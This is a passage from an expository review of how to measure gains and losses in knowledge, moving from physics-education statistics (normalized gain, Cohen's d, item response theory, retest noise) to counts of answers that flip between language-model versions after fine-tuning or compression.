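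The explanation is partly arithmetic. Zu shows that if final scores rise linearly with starting scores, the expected normalized gain is the same for everyone only when the slope is 1 − *g*. For this class, 1 − *g* was 0.88 but the actual slope was 0.29, so a student who started one point ahead of another finished, on average, less than a third of a point ahead. Some of that convergence probably isn't learning, because work by Navarrete and collaborators, which Zu cites, shows that measurement error alone can create a link between starting scores and individual normalized gains.

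*Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains* (Coletta, 2023) gives a more favourable picture of the average. If individual gains follow a bell curve, their mean is also the most typical value, and the mean and standard deviation together describe the whole distribution. This is compatible with Pawl's result, because a bell curve can be very wide. With a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, more than one student in ten would do worse after the course than before it. We can't tell from the shape of the curve whether those students started with high or low scores, or which answers they lost.

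### Normalized gain or Cohen's *d*?

Outside physics, education researchers often measure progress with Cohen's *d*, which is the rise in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) argue in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* that physics education researchers should use it too.

Suppose one group of students rises from 60% to 75% and another from 40% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 20 points in both. Each group improves by 15 points, so *d* is 0.75 for both, but the normalized gain is 0.375 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. Normalized gain favours the group that started higher, on the assumption that points are harder to earn near the top. Nissen and colleagues think this overcorrects, since students who already know more usually find it easier to learn more.

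They compared the two measures on tests in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, using data from 4,551 students in 89 courses at 17 institutions. A course's starting score had a correlation of 0.43 with its normalized gain and −0.11 with its *d*, the second of which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

The choice of measure greatly affected comparisons of men and women. Nissen and colleagues had suitable data for 43 courses, and men started with higher scores in 41 of them. Men learned more in 33 of the courses when learning was measured by normalized gain, but in only 22, about half, when it was measured by Cohen's *d* (the paper's discussion gives 23).

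In reply, Coletta and Steinert (2020) say that the supposed bias comes from leaving out a variable. Students who are good at scientific reasoning may both start with higher scores and learn more. If so, a link between starting scores and normalized gain isn't a flaw in the measure. They give five examples in which the bias disappears after careful analysis, and they recommend reporting scores on a reasoning test or the SAT alongside normalized gains. They also consider *d* less informative than normalized gain as a measure of teaching.

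This seems a good answer to the correlation of 0.43, which could reflect real differences between students. It doesn't fully explain the results for men and women, where the two measures give conflicting results for the same students. The measures conflict because they define equal progress differently, and data on ability can't show which definition is right. Nissen and colleagues call a course equitable if it doesn't widen the initial gap. In the example, the gap is 20 points before and after, so the course is equitable by their standard, even though normalized gain is higher for the stronger group.

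Cohen's *d* would double if the standard deviation in the example were 10 points instead of 20, even though no one had learned more. It also can't show how many right answers became wrong, because it is calculated from average scores and their spread. Readers can calculate either measure if each group's scores before and after are published, as Nissen and colleagues also recommend.

The same problem would arise for a language model that improved from 80% to 85% in English and from 40% to 45% in Swahili. Its normalized gain would be 0.25 in English and 0.08 in Swahili, even though the gap between the languages would still be 40 percentage points.

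### Following the answers to a single question

All of these measures treat an answer only as right or wrong. In *Transition Matrices*, Morris, Walter and colleagues (2017) track which wrong answer each student chose. For each question, they make a table with a row for each answer before the course and a column for each answer after it. The example below is for question 18 of the FCI, which asks what forces act on a boy swinging on a rope. The students took a physics course for future medical students at Rice University between 2000 and 2003. Each entry is a rate per 1,000 students.

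| Before ↓ / After → | A | C | E | D | B (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| E | 10 | 12 | 74 | 184 | 145 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 16 | 99 | 180 |
| B (right) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 135 |

The right answer, B, is gravity and the pull of the rope. Of every 1,000 students, 365 went from a wrong answer to B (last column) and 27 went from B to a wrong answer (bottom row). Only 162 had been right at the start, so the loss rate was 27 out of 162, or 16.7%. Most of those 27 switched to D, which adds an imaginary force in the direction of motion.

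The table also shows movement between wrong answers. The largest group, 184 of every 1,000 students, went from E to D. Both answers include the imaginary force, but E also has a force pushing the boy outward and leaves out the rope. Morris and colleagues count the switch as progress, and a normal score would not reflect it. They ranked the wrong answers by which ones higher-scoring students tend to choose. As they acknowledge, this doesn't guarantee that a higher-ranked answer is closer to real understanding.

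The method would be useful for safety fine-tuning, with an extra column for refusals. Many benchmarks would score a refusal and a wrong answer both as zero, but a model that now refuses a chemistry question it used to answer correctly has changed differently from one that now answers it wrong.

*Comparing pre/post item response curves to identify changes in misconceptions* (Walter and Smith, 2021) uses item response curves, which show the percentage of students at each total score who choose a given answer. If a course only raised students' total scores, those who scored 15 after it would answer much like those who scored 15 before it, and the curves would not change.

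Walter and Smith used data from 9,354 students to compare how likely those with a given total score were to answer each question correctly before and after their physics course. On all 30 questions, this likelihood had changed by more than chance would explain. The biggest change was on question 4, about the forces that a car and a truck exert on each other in a collision. After the course, low-scoring students were much more likely to know that the forces are equal than students with the same total had been before. On question 14, about the path of a bowling ball that falls from an aeroplane, students with a given total were less likely to be right after the course than before. This means that students as a whole improved less on question 14 than on the rest of the test, not necessarily that they got worse at it.

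Walter and Smith then looked at the 2,414 students whose totals had changed by no more than two points. By their threshold, the curves stayed similar on only 13 of the 30 questions. These students, too, had improved on the collision question. Since their totals had barely changed, they must have done worse on other questions, offsetting most of that gain. A teacher who saw only the totals would think they had learned almost nothing.

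### How a model differs from a class

In a class, many students take a short test, while a developer can test one model on thousands of questions. With hundreds of students, a teacher can estimate the loss rate on question 18 alone. A developer who runs each checkpoint once has only one before-and-after pair for each question, so a table like the one above has to combine many questions. But the developer can easily give a model hundreds of questions on biology, while 30 answers are too few to show much about one student's knowledge of a particular topic.

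A model's results are also harder to sort by starting level. Pawl, Bao and Zu all rely on students who begin with different scores, such as 8 or 22 out of 30, but in a single run a model's starting score on each question is either zero or one.

Developers could apply these formulas to subjects instead of students, but the result depends heavily on which formula they use. The invented model with five subjects has an overall normalized gain of 0.07. The average of its normalized gains by subject is −0.15, mainly because biology fell by 25 questions when it had only 30 left to gain, a normalized gain of −0.83. The average normalized change is 0.01. All three numbers come from the same answers, so plain counts of gains and losses for each subject seem better.

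The men and women in Nissen and colleagues' data took the tests themselves. A language model's users don't take the tests used to evaluate it, so an evaluation has to represent them through the questions they ask and the languages or dialects they write in. When a model loses a right answer, everyone who asks that question is worse off, rather than a single student.

In other ways, models are easier to study than students. Between two tests, students take other courses, and some drop out. PhysPort notes that some community colleges lose as many as half their students, which can make a course look more effective than it was. Nissen and colleagues had to statistically estimate the missing scores of the 42% of students in their data who lacked one of the two tests. A developer has no missing results to estimate and can retest an exact copy of the earlier checkpoint at any time.

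Scores can also fall because students lose interest. Nissen and colleagues deleted 43 final tests on which scores had fallen far more than usual, because they thought students were unlikely to have unlearned so much. Walter and Smith removed 181 students whose scores had dropped by six or more questions, assuming that they hadn't taken the second test seriously. Both decisions are reasonable, but they remove the largest losses from the data before analysis. Developers of AI models have much less reason to exclude large losses. A sudden drop in a model's score on one subject might come from a fault in the scoring software, but developers can check for that by reading the model's answers.

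## How many answers change when nothing has been learned

Students who take the same test twice change many of their answers even if nobody teaches them anything in between. Any count of gains and losses includes this retest noise, so a teacher needs to know how large it is before blaming a course for an answer that went from right to wrong.

In *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011) gave 100 students at a two-year college in Montreal the same mechanics test twice. The students took it in the first week of a course on electricity and magnetism and again within a week, in return for bonus points. They didn't know a second test was coming, and the course didn't review mechanics in between. Their average score barely changed, from 46.9% to 48.5%, and the correlation between first and second totals was 0.89. Yet 31% of individual answers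 changed, an average of 9.4 of the 30 questions per student.

Of all the answers, 8% changed from right to wrong, 10% from wrong to right, and 13% from one wrong option to another, which doesn't affect the score. The loss rate was 18% and the gain rate was 19%. Students repeated 82% of their right answers but only 57% of their wrong ones.

Lasry and colleagues call it puzzling that such unstable answers add up to such a stable total, but this is what happens when gains and losses mostly cancel. The average student had about 5.6 flips. If each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a student's total typically moves by the square root of 5.6, or 2.4 questions. That is 7.9 percentage points, close to the 8.5-point standard deviation that the study found. Students differed from one another by much more than this (the correlation implies a standard deviation of about 18 points), so their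 ranking was similar on both tests. Taking the test once could still have helped a little, since the 1.6-point rise in the average is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Students weren't picking at random, since that would have preserved only 20% of their right answers. Lasry and colleagues suggest that a student has a stable probability of choosing each option, rather than a stable answer.

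### Item response theory

Item response theory turns this idea into a formula. It describes each student by one number, their proficiency, and each item by up to three. Wang and Bao (2010), in *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory*, estimated the item numbers from 2,802 students who took the FCI near the start of a mechanics course at Ohio State University. On their scale, the average student has a proficiency of 0, and one unit is one standard deviation. A student with proficiency θ answers item *i* correctly with probability

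$$P_i(\theta) = c_i + \frac{1 - c_i}{1 + e^{-1.7\,a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

Plotted against proficiency, this is an S-shaped curve that rises from a floor towards 100%. The guessing parameter, *c*, is the height of the floor, which is the chance that a student with extremely low proficiency gets the item right. The difficulty, *b*, is the proficiency at which the curve is halfway between the floor and 100%, so harder items have curves further to the right. The discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the curve rises there. Putting Wang and Bao's estimates for three of the questions into the formula gives these chances of a right answer:

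| Question | *a* | *b* | *c* | Weak student (θ = −1) | Average student (θ = 0) | Strong student (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | −1.53 | 0.21 | 73% | 89% | 97% |
| 13 | 2.83 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 11% | 16% | 90% |
| 29 | 0.32 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 45% | 57% | 69% |

Question 1 is easy for everyone. Question 13 sharply separates strong students from average ones. Strong and average students do about equally well on question 29, and most students have a fair chance of getting it right one week and wrong the next.

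Choosing at random among five options would give a floor of 20%, but the estimates range from 2% to 34%. Some are low because the wrong options attract students with common misconceptions. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) notes that researchers have questioned whether a guessing parameter suits a test like this, and cites an analysis that found very little guessing.

The model also assumes that a single proficiency governs all 30 questions. Wang and Bao checked this and found that the strongest underlying factor in the answers was about five times as large as the next. This is good evidence that the test measures mainly one thing, though the gap is smaller than the tenfold one they describe as dominant.

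### Predicting the flips

Parmentier and Lamine used these curves to calculate how many answers should change between two tests if a student's proficiency stays the same and they remember nothing of the first test. If a student has probability *P* of getting an item right, the chance of answering it right and then wrong is *P*(1 − *P*), and so is the chance of answering it wrong and then right. The expected share of answers changing in each direction is the average of *P*(1 − *P*) over the items.

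Let *S* be the student's true score, meaning the average score they would get over many sittings. It equals the mean of the *P*s. The mean of their squares is *S*² plus their variance, so

$$\text{share changing in each direction} = \overline{P} - \overline{P^2} = S(1 - S) - \text{Var}(P)$$

In an invented example, a student is certain to get 50 of 100 questions right and has a 40% chance on each of the other 50. The true score is 70%, so *S*(1 − *S*) is 0.21. Each probability is 0.3 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.09. The formula gives 12%, or 12 losses and 12 gains on average. Counting directly gives the same result, because only the 50 uncertain questions can change and 50 × 0.4 × 0.6 is 12.

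The variance measures how unevenly a student's chances are spread over the items. If every item were a coin toss, the variance would be zero and 25% of answers would change in each direction, the figure Harmon and colleagues give for two models guessing on yes-or-no questions. If the difficulties were so well separated that a student was unsure about only one item at a time, Parmentier and Lamine calculate that at most about 1% of answers on a 30-question test would change in each direction.

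The FCI is much closer to the noisy end because many of its curves overlap. For students with a true score of 50%, the variance is about 0.07, so nearly 18% of all answers change from right to wrong and the same share change from wrong to right. Since half of the answers were right to begin with and half were wrong, the loss rate and the gain rate are each twice that share, or about 35%.

This 18% and the 18% loss rate in the Montreal study have different denominators. The table below compares rates with the same denominator, using Wang and Bao's parameters for a student with a true score of 47%, the Montreal average.

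| | Observed on retest | Predicted with no learning or memory |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, share of all answers | 8.4% | 17.6% |
| Wrong to right, share of all answers | 10.1% | 17.6% |
| Both directions, share of all answers | 18.5% | 35.2% |
| Loss rate | 18% | 37% |
| Gain rate | 19% | 33% |

The model predicts nearly twice as many flips as the study found. Parmentier and Lamine quote observed rates of 18% and 20% and attribute the gap largely to memory. The students took both tests within a week and may have repeated some answers they remembered.

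Davenport (2008), in *The Reliability of the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation*, provides some support for this. In that study, students took a similar mechanics test twice, four weeks apart, with no formal physics teaching in between. Group scores were again very stable, but introductory students gave the same answer to only about 60% of the questions, compared with 69% in Montreal. Fading memory would explain the difference, but so might the different test. (Students who had completed a course scored higher and were no more consistent.)

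Another possible explanation matters more for interpreting losses. A 50% chance in the fitted model could mean that every student of that proficiency is unsure about the item, or equally that half of them firmly know the answer and half firmly don't. Wang and Bao's estimates come from a single sitting, where both cases would produce the same results, but in the second case nobody's answer would change on a retest. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and if so, the model would predict too many flips even for students with no memory of the first test.

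### Do strong students learn more and forget less?

The pattern in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, in which students who started higher had higher gain rates and lower loss rates, seems to suggest that they do. But the same pattern appears in the model when nobody learns or forgets anything:

| True score, same on both tests | Share changing each way | Gain rate | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
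| 34% | 18% | 27% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% | 35% | 35% |
| 74% | 16% | 61% | 21% |

A strong student's wrong answers are often slips that they will probably get right next time, while a weak student's right answers are more often luck. The share of answers that change is similar at all three levels, but the weak student has few right answers to lose, so a similar number of changes gives a much higher loss rate.

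This removes the main reason for thinking that strong students learn more. The pattern is real, and Chini and Pond found it too. They report that the losses in the original study exceeded the noise from guessing, but this is a weak test because guessing is only one source of noise. The average student, with a 57% chance of getting question 29 right, isn't guessing blindly but will still often give a different answer the second time.

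Parmentier and Lamine also compared the model with the original data, this time allowing proficiency to change during the course. The predicted gain and loss rates matched the real ones fairly well. But they had calculated each group's final score from its observed gain and loss rates, so the model predicted only how a known net change divided into gains and losses. The match also doesn't show that the losses were noise, because students who really did learn some ideas and lose others over a semester could produce the same totals.

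Some learning is uneven. The model uses the same item curves before and after a course, but Walter and Smith's comparison showed that such curves shift. A single proficiency can't describe a student who gets better at Newton's third law and worse at something else.

Chini and Pond found that mini-studio courses had higher gains and lower losses than traditional ones. This finding also holds in part, because the groups started at similar levels, so starting score can't explain the difference. But under the model, a course that raises proficiency more will have both a higher gain rate and a lower loss rate. The lower losses therefore aren't separate evidence that mini-studios cause less confusion, since they may just be another sign that the students learned more.

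Parmentier and Lamine go further and argue that weaker students learned more. They converted each group's scores before and after the course into proficiencies, and the groups that started lowest rose the most. This argument assumes that one unit of proficiency represents the same amount of learning everywhere on the scale. The choice of scale makes a big difference. On a hypothetical test they describe, the same normalized gain of 0.34 corresponds to a rise of 2 units for a student who starts at 8%, 1 unit for one who starts at 30%, and only half a unit for one who starts at 80%. Most of the data came from American high schools and the rest from colleges and universities, and Parmentier and Lamine acknowledge that differences between institutions could explain the result.

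### Regression to the mean

The difficulty with sorting students by their first score also applies to sorting questions by their first result. The student in the invented example, who is certain of 50 questions and has a 40% chance on each of the other 50, typically gets 70 right on a first test, made up of the 50 certain ones and 20 of the others. On a second test, the student typically gets the same 50 right but only 8 of those 20, so accuracy on the questions that were right the first time falls from 100% to 83%. Accuracy on the 30 that were wrong rises from 0 to 40%, which adds 12 correct answers and keeps the total at 70.

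The student hasn't changed between the two attempts. Questions answered correctly the first time can only stay right or become wrong, so any noise in those answers shows up as a loss. Selecting questions by the first result includes some that the student got right by luck, and the student wasn't as lucky on them the second time.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* illustrates it with blood pressure. Extreme readings tend to be closer to average on a second measurement, because random error made some of the first readings extreme. A doctor who treated only the patients with the highest readings would see an improvement even if the treatment did nothing.

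In education, the effect can make good students appear to get worse. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* re-examines data on children who received arithmetic training. Their scores hardly changed overall, with a median rise of less than a fifth of a standard deviation by the end of training and no significant change at a later follow-up. But children who did well on the first test tended to do worse on the next. The paper attributes the changes mainly to random variation.

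Regression to the mean also affects Parmentier and Lamine's conclusion about weaker students. They treated each group's observed starting score as its true score, because individual luck should average out in groups averaging about 1,400 students. Luck doesn't average out when students are grouped by those same scores, because the lowest group contains more than its share of students who had a bad day. With a retest correlation of 0.89, students who start 20 points below the average should finish about 2 points closer to it with no teaching. That is small compared with the gains in many courses, but it makes the weakest students' learning look larger than it was.

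*Normal gains* applies a similar argument to Bao's method of comparing the average of individual normalized gains with the class figure. A student who is unlucky on the first test has more room to improve and usually does, so measurement error creates a spurious negative correlation between starting scores and individual gains. The paper concludes that the difference Bao interpreted "carries no information about how students at different pretest levels learn". This seems too strong as a general claim, because the paper's model assumes that learning doesn't depend on starting knowledge. In a real class it may, and the difference could then reflect both learning and error.

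Noise can therefore make strong students look better or worse at learning, depending on the measure. It raises their gain rate because many of their wrong answers were slips, and lowers their individual normalized gain because some of their high starting scores were lucky.

Medical researchers account for regression to the mean by giving a placebo to a comparison group, whose readings also drift back towards the average. A physics teacher could compare a course's loss rate with that of similar students who took the test twice without taking the course. If a language model's answers vary from run to run, developers can make the same comparison by testing the earlier checkpoint twice.

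## Single-run comparisons of the same questions on two model versions

Most published comparisons of model versions have no such control. Researchers run the old and new versions once each on the same questions and count the answers that went from right to wrong.

The practice began with image classifiers. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use the term negative flip for an image that the old classifier labels correctly and its replacement gets wrong. They imagine a photo software update that makes fewer mistakes overall but mislabels some photos the old version got right, which the owner would see as a step backward. Their negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of images, which is the same as the loss share.

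Negative flips occurred even between equally accurate classifiers. Two networks that differed only in their random starting values both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If each network was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the test images without changing overall accuracy.

Randomness in training probably explains most of these flips. Yan and colleagues built two classifiers, each averaging the outputs of its own sixteen small networks. When they replaced one classifier with the other, 1.7% of images went from being classified correctly to incorrectly, compared with 6.4% when they replaced one small network with another. Averaging also made the classifiers more accurate, which by itself reduces these losses. But the losses also fell from 30% to 9% of the number expected if the two classifiers' errors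 were unrelated.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applied the negative flip rate to language models by comparing an older and a newer model fine-tuned for the same task. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of items went from right to wrong, so 10.44% must have gone from wrong to right. Training the new model to imitate the old one wherever the new one was making mistakes cut the loss share to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose to 79.5%, so some of the reduction in losses came from having a better model.

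Echterhoff and colleagues also want developers to count changes from one wrong answer to another, because users learn to work around familiar mistakes. Other researchers have built the negative flip rate into training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) trains a model to decline unanswerable questions about images while limiting how many correct answers it gives up. The method can only replace an answer with an abstention, so no newly correct answers can hide the losses.

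### Flips in models that have learned nothing

Compression is a useful comparison because it reduces the computing a model needs without teaching it anything. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) used seven benchmarks to test six ways of storing a model's numbers less precisely. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Losses and gains also roughly balanced in Kübler and colleagues' compressed Llama model.

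Rounding a model's weights can't teach it new facts, so the gains must be a kind of noise. Many of the losses are probably noise too, but perhaps not all of them. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips did significantly worse in open-ended conversations, which suggests that flips can accompany real damage even when accuracy stays steady.

The close balance between gains and losses is odd. On a test with four options per question, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, but a wrong answer can change to only one right one. Random disturbances should therefore cause more losses than gains, especially if the model starts with more right answers than wrong ones.

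Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by how close each decision was, measured as the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to its first and second choices. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances are more likely to change close decisions, so wrong answers change more often. One form of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

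This is only part of the explanation. In a model with 60% accuracy, those rates would turn 3.0% of all answers from right to wrong and change another 5.3% that were already wrong. If a third of the changed wrong answers became right, the gains would be only 1.8% of all answers. More than half would have to become right to balance the losses. Dutta and colleagues note that the share is usually above a third because the remaining options aren't equally likely. Presumably the right answer is often the model's second choice.

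Flips were more common on hard tasks and in small models. The same 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. A developer therefore can't use one fixed allowance for noise on every benchmark.

### One name, two denominators

Papers often use the same name for different fractions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the fraction of *initially right* items that become wrong, which is the loss rate. Yan and colleagues and Echterhoff and colleagues instead divide the number of items that go from right to wrong by the total number of items.

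The two definitions of negative flip rate can give very different figures. When Sheng and Lu compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the older model got 951 right, and the newer one got 277 of those wrong. The negative flip rate is 29.1% by their definition, which divides by the 951, but 9.2% by the original one, which divides by all 3,000. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, so the newer model must have correctly answered about 259 questions that the older one got wrong.

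The gap is widest for weak models. In one update that Echterhoff and colleagues studied, from Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 26.7% to 29.9%. The loss share was 11.6% of all the problems, which is 43% of those the older model could solve.

Dutta and colleagues measure flips, the sum of gains and losses divided by all items. Harmon and colleagues describe their measure in words as a fraction of the items that a model knew before training, but their formula divides by all items. Readers can convert between the two fractions if a paper gives the initial accuracy.

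### Losses and gains by training stage

Harmon and colleagues' study covers the widest range of training. They used 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into almost 100 narrower areas. The models reasoned in writing before giving the letter of their answer. The table below gives the range of overall results for each kind of training, as percentages of all items, corrected for guessing.

| Starting model and training | Lost | Gained |
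|---|---|---|
| Base model, more pretraining on code | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Base model, more pretraining on mathematics | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Base model, instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Base model, reasoning training (without one outlier) | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Instruction-tuned model, reasoning training on a small dataset | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Instruction-tuned model, reasoning training on a large dataset | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

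Losses were generally smaller than earlier research on repeated training had suggested, and larger models tended to lose less. Training on small datasets changed little in either direction. With large datasets, the results varied so much that Harmon and colleagues found no single factor to explain them, although a broad mix of training subjects seemed to help. Averaging the weights of the models from before and after training did not reliably prevent losses.

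The overall figures don't show the large differences between subjects. The next table shows them for Llama 3.1 8B after instruction tuning and for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model made from a Qwen base model.

| Subject group | Llama lost | Llama gained | QwQ lost | QwQ gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
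| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Common sense | 6.9 | 11.2 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 13.8 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| All | 10.8 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 10.3 |

Llama's gains and losses almost cancel overall, but in culture it lost over six times as many answers as it gained, and in mathematics it gained more than twice as many as it lost. Harmon and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of the instruction-tuned and reasoning models they compared with the corresponding base models.

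The subject groups don't really support the conclusion that post-training makes models better at reasoning and worse at remembering facts. "Culture" consists of just two tasks, one on recommending films and one on sports. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and a reading comprehension test, neither of which depends much on remembered facts. Most of the factual subjects in MMLU, such as history, law and medicine, are in the liberal arts and science groups, where Llama gained more than it lost. Harmon and colleagues grouped benchmarks partly because they showed similar trends, which makes differences between the groups look sharper.

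These comparisons also can't separate safety training from the rest of post-training. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in models with up to 80 billion weights. They found that instruction tuning changed models the most, while preference training had milder effects and sometimes restored lost abilities. Safety training often uses preference methods, so it may cause disproportionately few of the losses, but that would also depend on the training data.

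### Right answers in the wrong format

Some of the losses reflected answer formatting rather than lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues told models to end with a line such as "Answer: B", and software then searched for the letter. A model that solved the problem but wrote its answer differently could be marked wrong.

When they read the answers, they found several such failures. When the options were numbers, models trained heavily on code sometimes gave a number instead of the matching letter. Others put the answer inside Python code. A mathematics model that appeared to have lost 21.4% of all items, the outlier in the table of training stages, often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

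The wording of the prompt also mattered. Models with extra pretraining on code seemed to forget a great deal when Harmon and colleagues asked questions in a chat format, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples. Prompt wording can also exaggerate gains, because base models often need careful prompting to use what they have learned. Harmon and colleagues therefore think much of the apparent gain from instruction tuning reflects better use of existing knowledge.

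How much a format failure matters depends on who is using the model. A student who asks for the area of a circle doesn't care whether the model writes "B" or the number itself, but the number might break a company's product if its software expects a single letter. An evaluation should count these failures separately from wrong answers, which requires someone to read a sample of the losses.

### Testing a correction for guessing

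On a multiple-choice test, a lucky guess before training followed by an unlucky one afterwards looks like a forgotten fact. Harmon and colleagues try to subtract such cases. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random from *k* options. A random pick misses *k* − 1 times for every hit, so if accuracy before training is *a*, lucky guesses make up (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of all items. They multiply this by the error rate after training, 1 − *b*:

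$$\text{estimated chance losses} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b)$$

Their formula for chance gains gives the same number, so the correction normally makes gains and losses smaller without changing the difference between them.

The worked example in the 2025 version of the paper doesn't match the formula. For a fall from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, Harmon and colleagues say that the raw loss of 10 percentage points becomes about 6, which implies subtracting 4. The formula gives a correction of 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2 points, which leaves a loss of 8.

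A more serious problem is that the formula itself can count items as forgotten when the model has forgotten nothing. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test before and after training, and knows exactly the same facts both times. Under the paper's assumptions, it knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the other 26.7%. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing right and then wrong is 1/4 × 3/4, so 5% of all items will look like losses. The formula subtracts only 0.2/3 × 0.2, or 1.3%, so it would still count 3.7% of the test as forgotten.

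The formula wrongly treats success after training as unrelated to what the model knew before. It gives each lucky guess a 20% chance of becoming wrong because the model gets 20% of all questions wrong. But that average includes questions the model knows. Lucky guesses happen only on questions it doesn't know, where a new guess among four options will be wrong 75% of the time. When knowledge stays the same, the expected loss share from guessing is (1 − *a*)/*k*, where *a* is the model's accuracy and *k* is the number of answer options.

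| Accuracy before and after | Losses from independent guessing | Amount the formula subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

On a four-option test, the formula is correct only for a model that answers at random. It removes a smaller fraction of the false losses as accuracy rises, and almost none of them for the strongest models.

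Real models don't guess independently, however, and assuming that they do causes an error in the other direction. A model that doesn't know an answer may still prefer the same option every time, in which case guessing causes no flips. Harmon and colleagues' comparison for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, shows how much this might matter. The model hardly improved even on the mathematics it was trained for, and they suspect that its training left it largely unchanged. After their correction, it had lost 1.3% of items and gained 1.4%. If every question had four options, its results imply an accuracy of about 84%, and independent guessing at that level would leave about 3% of items lost and 3% gained after the correction. The actual changes were smaller, so the model probably repeated many of its guesses.

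INTELLECT-2 is therefore a rough substitute for testing one model twice. A corrected loss of 1% or 2% in a similar model could easily be noise, but the 15.7% that QwQ lost in culture is much harder to explain that way. Smaller models probably have more noise, so they would need their own comparison. Harmon and colleagues' tables give standard deviations, usually below one point for the overall figures, but these low values don't rule out noise, because the number of chance flips can be very stable even when the individual flips are random.

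### When the average hardly moves

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, report that gains and losses almost cancelled out. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 256 medical exam questions, then tested it on 512 questions from each of four unrelated tasks covering science, arithmetic and two kinds of common sense. Averaged over two training runs, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, a net gain of 0.05 percentage points. That is about 73 losses and 74 gains per run, out of 2,048 questions.

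Cho and colleagues don't correct for guessing, and they say that such flips don't prove the model has lost any knowledge. Even so, someone who relied on the original model would find dozens of answers changed, although the overall score rose by about one question.

In another experiment, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,024 examples of a three-way classification task. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over two runs. Retention is the fraction of initially right answers that stayed right, averaged over the four unrelated tasks.

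| Learning rate | New task | Mean of unrelated tasks | Worst unrelated task | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 94.7% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 89.6% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82.2% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 32.9% |

At the lowest rate, the mean barely changed, but the model still lost 3% of its right answers. Raising the rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ lowered the mean by only one more point, but it doubled the fall on the worst task and raised the loss rate from 10.4% to 17.8%. A developer who looked only at the mean might consider these two settings almost equally safe.

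The extra losses brought no benefit here, because the lowest rate also gave the best result on the new task. That ranking is uncertain because each setting had only two runs, and at 3 × 10⁻⁷ the two runs differed by about 10 points on the new task.

The worst-task figure depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose one run loses 10 points on science and none on arithmetic, while another does the opposite. Averaging the worst result from each run gives −10, but averaging each task across runs and then picking the worst gives −5. Cho and colleagues use the first method in this table and the second in some of their other comparisons, and they explain the difference.

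Picking the worst of several tasks also makes chance declines look like damage from training. In the medical experiment, the worst unrelated task fell by 1.56 points on average. With 512 questions per task and about 7% of answers flipping, the standard error for one task is about 1.2 points. Even if training made no difference to any of the four tasks, the worst would fall by about 1.2 points on average, so most of the 1.56 could be chance. The 19.6-point fall in the learning-rate table is far too large to be chance.

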